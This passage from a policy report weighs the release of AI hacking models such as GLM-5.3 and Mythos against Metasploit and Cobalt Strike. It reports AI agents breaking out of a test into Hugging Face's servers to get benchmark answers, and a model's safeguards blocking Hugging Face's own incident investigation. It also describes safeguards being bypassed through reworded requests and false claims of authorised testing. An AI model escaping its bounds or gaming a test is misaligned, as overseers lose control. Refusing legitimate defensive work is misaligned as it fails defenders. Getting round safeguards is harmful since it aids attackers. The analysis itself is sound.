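|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find flaws in source code and trigger them | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: write exploits for well-protected software | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0%; GLM-5.2, the previous version: 24.4% |
| Irregular's 13 simulated attacks | Completed 3 at least once | Irregular's best result for an open model |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | Best open-weight model | Level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier |

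The model finds flaws about as well as its closed rivals but is worse at turning them into exploits. Its safeguards are also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in that comparison. But researchers at Epoch AI also had no trouble with refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers. They described the job as a security exercise, and no company hosting the model, including Z.ai, stopped them.

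*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that took advantage of a delay called the patch gap. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the code of a security fix is visible before the update containing it reaches users. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw, though this used to take time and expertise. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available on the day each version came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer.

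In one attempt the model found a fix for a memory error and used the error to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the user's files. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until opening the page was enough to send the file to the attacker. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Against the most recent versions it also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October.

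Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the target. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay some of that, but only once. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

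### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

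A rush of newly published critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called Black October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited his claim and the warnings it was meant to answer. On 10 April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences if such capabilities spread "could be severe". Lambert thought both exaggerated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" because attackers would have zero-days for almost all software, which Lambert found more reasonable. So far, Lambert wrote, the chaos had reached only those who run large digital products.

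He largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it", and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of instability without predicting catastrophe. He said of the Firefox result that an exploit is only one step, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the page.

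The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what a leak of Mythos in April would have done. By late August, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws for more than four months. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before most of that work. A month is also a short time, because Epoch AI's researchers needed a large budget and much preparation before their attacks worked, and victims often discover break-ins late. The October disclosures that Lambert describes are not clear evidence for the other side either, because defenders with AI models also publish more flaws, and most of the disclosures need not have led to attacks. Anthropic's warning is hard to test because the company said only that the consequences could be severe.

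### Mythos under restricted access

In June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 for approved organisations only and Fable 5 for anyone. Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards that passed suspicious requests to an older, weaker model. On 12 June, within days of the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) recounts that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it...* that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night to be sure of complying.

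The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, said a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) prompted the order, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Anthropic said it disagreed with how the government had handled the matter.

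The Commerce Department first allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, then lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Access resumed the next day. Information Age reported that Fable 5 returned to the public, but Mythos 5 returned only to certain US organisations, and Australian government agencies that had used it did not regain access. Open-weight models remained available throughout. In CyberScoop's *A builder's view of the AI arms race*, Greg Otto and David Slater, whose company Armadin builds security products on AI models, discussed why switching off American models may do little to weaken adversaries who can use Chinese ones.

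Anthropic has kept the split between the two versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, describes the latest pair as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### What the developers could do about abuse

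| Release | Cut off the user | Trace the user | Sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike, sold to vetted buyers | Customers: yes. Cracked copies: only by getting their servers shut down | Sometimes, through servers and stolen licences | Yes, and the court order followed |
| HexStrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI, free to download | No | Only if the user's server gives the tool away | Hard without knowing who the user is |
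| GLM-5.3, open weights | Only on Z.ai's own service | Only on Z.ai's own service | Only over a breach of the licence, by a user Z.ai can identify |
| Mythos and Fable, hosted by Anthropic | Yes, within hours | Yes, through accounts and requests | Possible over a breach of the terms of use |

Fortra could sue because it had kept its copyright and sold licences. Its lawsuit worked against the servers that cracked copies of Cobalt Strike need to control a victim's machines. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware to study Firefox's code needs no such server until the attack begins, so a provider has nothing to shut down while the model is writing the exploit. According to its download page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai also attaches a licence to the weights, but someone already breaking computer-crime law is unlikely to respect it.

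A developer has the most control over a model it hosts, provided that it notices the abuse. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in closed models from xAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A company can fix a hosted model after such a discovery, and every user gets the fixed version. Hosting also let Anthropic shut out every foreign user on 12 June, but this also shut out the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software.

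## Arguments by analogy: where AI hacking agents resemble the older tools

Both sides of the dispute over Mythos draw comparisons with older tools. Supporters of wide release cite Metasploit as a tool that people feared but that turned out well. Anthropic cites fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes, to argue that AI will favour defenders in the end but may do harm first. These comparisons are useful only if whatever made the older tool safe is also true of the new one.

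### A test from an earlier dispute over AI

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews with it. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics borrowed from computer security too. They said that malicious people would build such a model anyway, and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether such arguments hold outside software. Their framework comes down to three questions about anything a researcher might publish:

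- Would attackers get the capability anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another?
- Could they use it?
- Could defenders find a fix and get it to everyone who needs it?

Publishing knowledge makes the most difference to people who can apply it but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code widens the zone to include script kiddies.

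Software flaws do fairly well on this test. Attackers can often find the flaws themselves, vendors can usually write patches within weeks, and automatic updates deliver them. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's entire lock system.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected publishing AI research to help defenders less than disclosing software flaws does, mainly because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a fake voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Detection software is of limited help because attackers can train their models to evade it.

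This reason for doubt applies only partly to hacking agents. If an agent exploits the memory error in Paperbox, the vendor can patch it like any other flaw. But the attacker linked to CyberStrikeAI got into hundreds of firewalls through weak passwords, and bad password habits are about as hard to change as trust in a familiar voice. Publishing a model also helps defenders less directly than publishing a flaw. The vendor can learn what to fix from a report on the Paperbox flaw, but with a new model, somebody must first run it on Paperbox's code and check the results.

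### Three tools under the test

| Tool | Would attackers have it anyway? | Can they use it? | Can defenders fix the problem and spread the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit module for a patched flaw | Skilled attackers could write their own exploit | Yes, with little skill | The patch exists, but many users have not installed it |
| Cracked red-team tool | Professional gangs could switch to another tool | Yes, once they are inside a network | No patch stops it; defenders must detect it or get its servers shut down |
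| Model that finds zero-days | Probably, some months later | Yes, even without security training | Each flaw needs its own patch, and maintainers are short of time |

The Metasploit module is the mildest case because it exploits only one flaw and stops working against any office that installs the patch. A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike stays useful for longer because it doesn't depend on a particular flaw, but an attacker must break in before using it.

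The answers for the model are less certain. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, was comparable to Mythos Preview, and that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The Aisle result is weaker than it sounds because, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Aisle tested whether models could reason about exploits, not whether they could build them. Mythos Preview stood out at building them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

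GPT-5.5 is better evidence that attackers would have had the capability anyway, although OpenAI hosts the model and can close an abuser's account. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this argument as an excuse for release. They ask researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow, because otherwise every laboratory can justify publishing by saying another would do it anyway. That is sensible advice for developers willing to follow it, but it doesn't stop others from releasing open weights. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. Restricting a hosted model therefore probably delays attackers by months.

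Using such a model takes little skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Older models were already enough for ordinary break-ins. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to get into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was an authorised tester. They flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and carried on.

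Repair is the weak point. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Like Mosk, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that fixing will become the bottleneck because maintainers lack time. That shortage varies widely between projects. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, against a monthly average of 21.5 the year before. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, stopped paying for bug reports in early 2026 because worthless AI-written ones had overwhelmed them. The reports then improved so much that handling the good ones took hours every day. Some products will never be patched. In a talk summarised in runZero's *The shadow era AI, exploits,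 and cybersecurity's 90s comeback*, Metasploit's creator H.D. Moore warned that flaws in abandoned systems would become permanent skeleton keys.

### The arguments for wide release

The security researcher Joshua Saxe wrote *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order had led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. He argued that attackers didn't need more zero-days. In his experience, hired testers nearly always got into the companies he worked for, and criminals could too. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding criminals back, the new models should have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he saw none. In his view, defenders lack labour. Saxe hopes that each security engineer will eventually direct a hundred agents that find and fix problems, and he thinks developing them will require wide access,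 including for students and hobbyists.

The lack of a surge is weak evidence for releasing Mythos, because Anthropic had been restricting it, and we would expect no surge if the restriction was working. The lack of a surge after GPT-5.5's general release in April supports Saxe's view, but two months is a short time in which to notice break-ins.

Saxe also appeals to history. People feared Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux (a free operating system for security testing), and each time, he writes, the argument that such tools benefit defenders "won, because it was the correct one". The tools did stay available, but that doesn't show that they prevented more break-ins than they caused. Nobody has a comparison showing how many break-ins restricting Metasploit would have prevented. Saxe's list also leaves out Cobalt Strike, the tool whose harm is best documented. He does say that he would support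 locking down a model if the evidence changed.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues instead in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same class of capabilities that attackers can get. It describes security as a race to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate the response and spread the patch. Many people can share this work on an open-source project, while a closed product depends on one vendor. Keeping code secret also protects it less than before, because AI can help reconstruct it from the finished program.

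This argument conflates two kinds of openness. If Paperbox's maker publishes the software's code, volunteers can help fix it. If somebody publishes the weights of a hacking model, both the volunteers and Paperbox's attackers get the model. Publishing the weights helps defenders catch up if attackers already have an equally good model. Otherwise, both sides get it at once, and attackers may be quicker to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because no standard quality checks exist, while attackers have no such constraint.

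The same model also does not help attackers and defenders equally. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on attacking and repairing the same 209 published memory flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in 161 attacks and 175 repairs. In five other software environments, where the flaws had no public solutions, repair scored higher in two and attack in three. When AI attackers could respond to AI repairs, the attackers won 115 of 117 rounds. That result exaggerates their strength, because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for them. The rounds also continued from one another, so they amount to far fewer than 117 independent trials.

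The best evidence for openness comes from an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the company's servers to find the answers to a benchmark. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, replied that hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware crews do. The incident still shows that defenders need a model whose safeguards won't block their work in an emergency. Approved access could also provide one, but only to defenders who had arranged it beforehand.

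Jason Haddix, a security tester, took a position between the two camps in Executive Offense's *Security in a post-Mythos world*. He thought Mythos was a different category of risk from Metasploit, because Metasploit packaged known exploits while Mythos finds zero-days on demand. He understood why Anthropic restricted it but would have preferred a larger rollout, since big companies with good security got the best tool first and small ones had to wait. He also doubted that the restriction would last, and said a group on Discord had already gained access by guessing the model's name.

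Haddix adds that fixing flaws has always been harder than finding them, which complicates his case for a larger rollout. A small office running Paperbox gains little from a list of flaws that only the vendor can fix. It would gain more from help finding its exposed machines and installing patches, and many cheaper models can do some of this work.

### The arguments for delay

Anthropic bases its historical case on fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues write that when people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, others worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now a standard defence, and OSS-Fuzz runs them on important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders too, "eventually", after a transition that may be "tumultuous". They don't say when the transition will end, so the prediction is hard to test.

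The comparison with fuzzers works for finding flaws. A software maker can run a fuzzer or a model on new code before shipping it, and attackers can't use a flaw that never reaches customers. But a fuzzer only produces an input that crashes the program, and someone still has to turn the crash into an exploit, which Mythos Preview can also do. A month before Mythos was announced, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so fuzzers were a better comparison for Opus 4.6 than for Mythos.

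Cobalt Strike is a closer precedent for what an agent does after breaking in, and the two kinds of tool are already merging. Outflank's *MCP Beyond the Spec* appears alongside an announcement that the security company SpecterOps has released open-source AI plug-ins for red teams, including one for Cobalt Strike. The history of fuzzers is a reason to expect better software, but not necessarily fewer successful intrusions, because cleaner code does little against an intruder with a stolen password.

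Even if defenders win in the long run, they may need a head start. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled this as a race. The attacker must discover a flaw and write an exploit. The vendor must discover it, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes another nine weeks to reach every customer. Each side has a fixed chance of completing its current step each week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with the paper's estimates for each model, gives these averages:

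| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the vendor (the attacker uses Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If the attacker and the vendor both get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from one and a half weeks to three. The patch comes first if only the vendor gets the model.

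In the full model, which also lets attackers work back from a shipped patch to the flaw, the best head start for Mythos Preview was about 168 days. That number is less reliable than the general point, because the weekly probabilities came from GPT-5.1 playing five expert personas, and Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves. They also assume that attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere during the head start. By AISI's measurements, an open-weight rival could appear within four or five months.

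Justin Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, draws a different lesson from history. Metasploit once contained many exploits for web browsers, and criminals could cheaply rent kits that attacked anyone who visited a web page. Elze credits the end of this to browsers dropping plug-ins such as Java and Flash, and to new Windows protections that made exploits less reliable, rather than to faster patching. Thieves who stole card data from shop tills lost much of their business when chip cards and better encryption left less worth stealing. Attackers then moved on to features that companies couldn't easily switch off, such as Office macros.

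Redesigning software takes years, and people suffered many attacks while they waited. A delay of a few months gives vendors time to patch flaws that a model has already found, but not to change how their products work. Elze's history is a reason for optimism about the long run, but it offers little guidance on when to release a model. He also thinks stolen passwords and old flaws are a greater threat to most organisations than AI-made zero-days, though he expects AI to make slow patching more dangerous.

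Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected less to the delay than to Anthropic making the decision alone. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they complained that outsiders couldn't judge the decision because Anthropic had not published how often Mythos Preview reported flaws in sound code. They also worried about less common software. The roughly 50 organisations with access mostly made popular products, which models' training covers best. An attacker who understood medical devices or industrial controls could use the model against products that Anthropic's own staff were not equipped to check.

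Schneier and Lie want independent audits, compulsory performance figures and funded access for researchers, none of which requires general release. Anthropic has since met part of the demand for access by expanding its verification programme, but it still decides who qualifies. Schneier and Lie don't discuss how each additional user increases the risk of a leak.

### What the older tools could not do

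Happe and colleagues identify three ways in which hacking agents differ from older tools: they behave unpredictably, the harm they can do is open-ended, and many more people can use them. Each has precedents. Fuzzers are also unpredictable, but they only produce "inert findings". Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but it had a fixed set of modules, and a person chose the target. These tools had some limits that made up for the ones they lacked. Happe and colleagues argue that agents remove all these limits at once.

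Even an honest tester can do serious harm with an AI hacking agent, because the agent can choose a new target on its own. A Metasploit module doesn't switch targets when the first one proves difficult. In July, agents that OpenAI had given a test to solve broke into Hugging Face to get the answers.

Coordinated disclosure is also hard to apply to an agent that can attack almost any software, because its developer has no single vendor to warn. Metasploit as a whole had the same problem, but each of its modules, like an exploit for Paperbox, affected one vendor that could be warned. Project Glasswing is the nearest substitute, but it protected only the products that its members checked and repaired.

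A published agent can also become more dangerous without further work by its author. Cochise, a hacking agent that Happe and Cito built, became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models that appeared around November 2025. Metasploit grew after its release too, but somebody had to write each new module, and the project could decline to publish one. Anyone who has downloaded HexStrike-AI can connect it to a newer model, and its developer cannot prevent this. A safety review on the day of release therefore covers only the models available that day. Happe and colleagues recommend that developers test every agent with at least two models to find out how much of its ability comes from the agent itself.

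They generally favour open-weight models because defenders can inspect and use them freely, but for models with offensive capabilities they recommend closed weights and checks on who the customers are. Hugging Face instead proposes that a person approve an agent's riskier steps. This could stop an honest tester's agent from attacking the wrong company, but a criminal would approve the attack.
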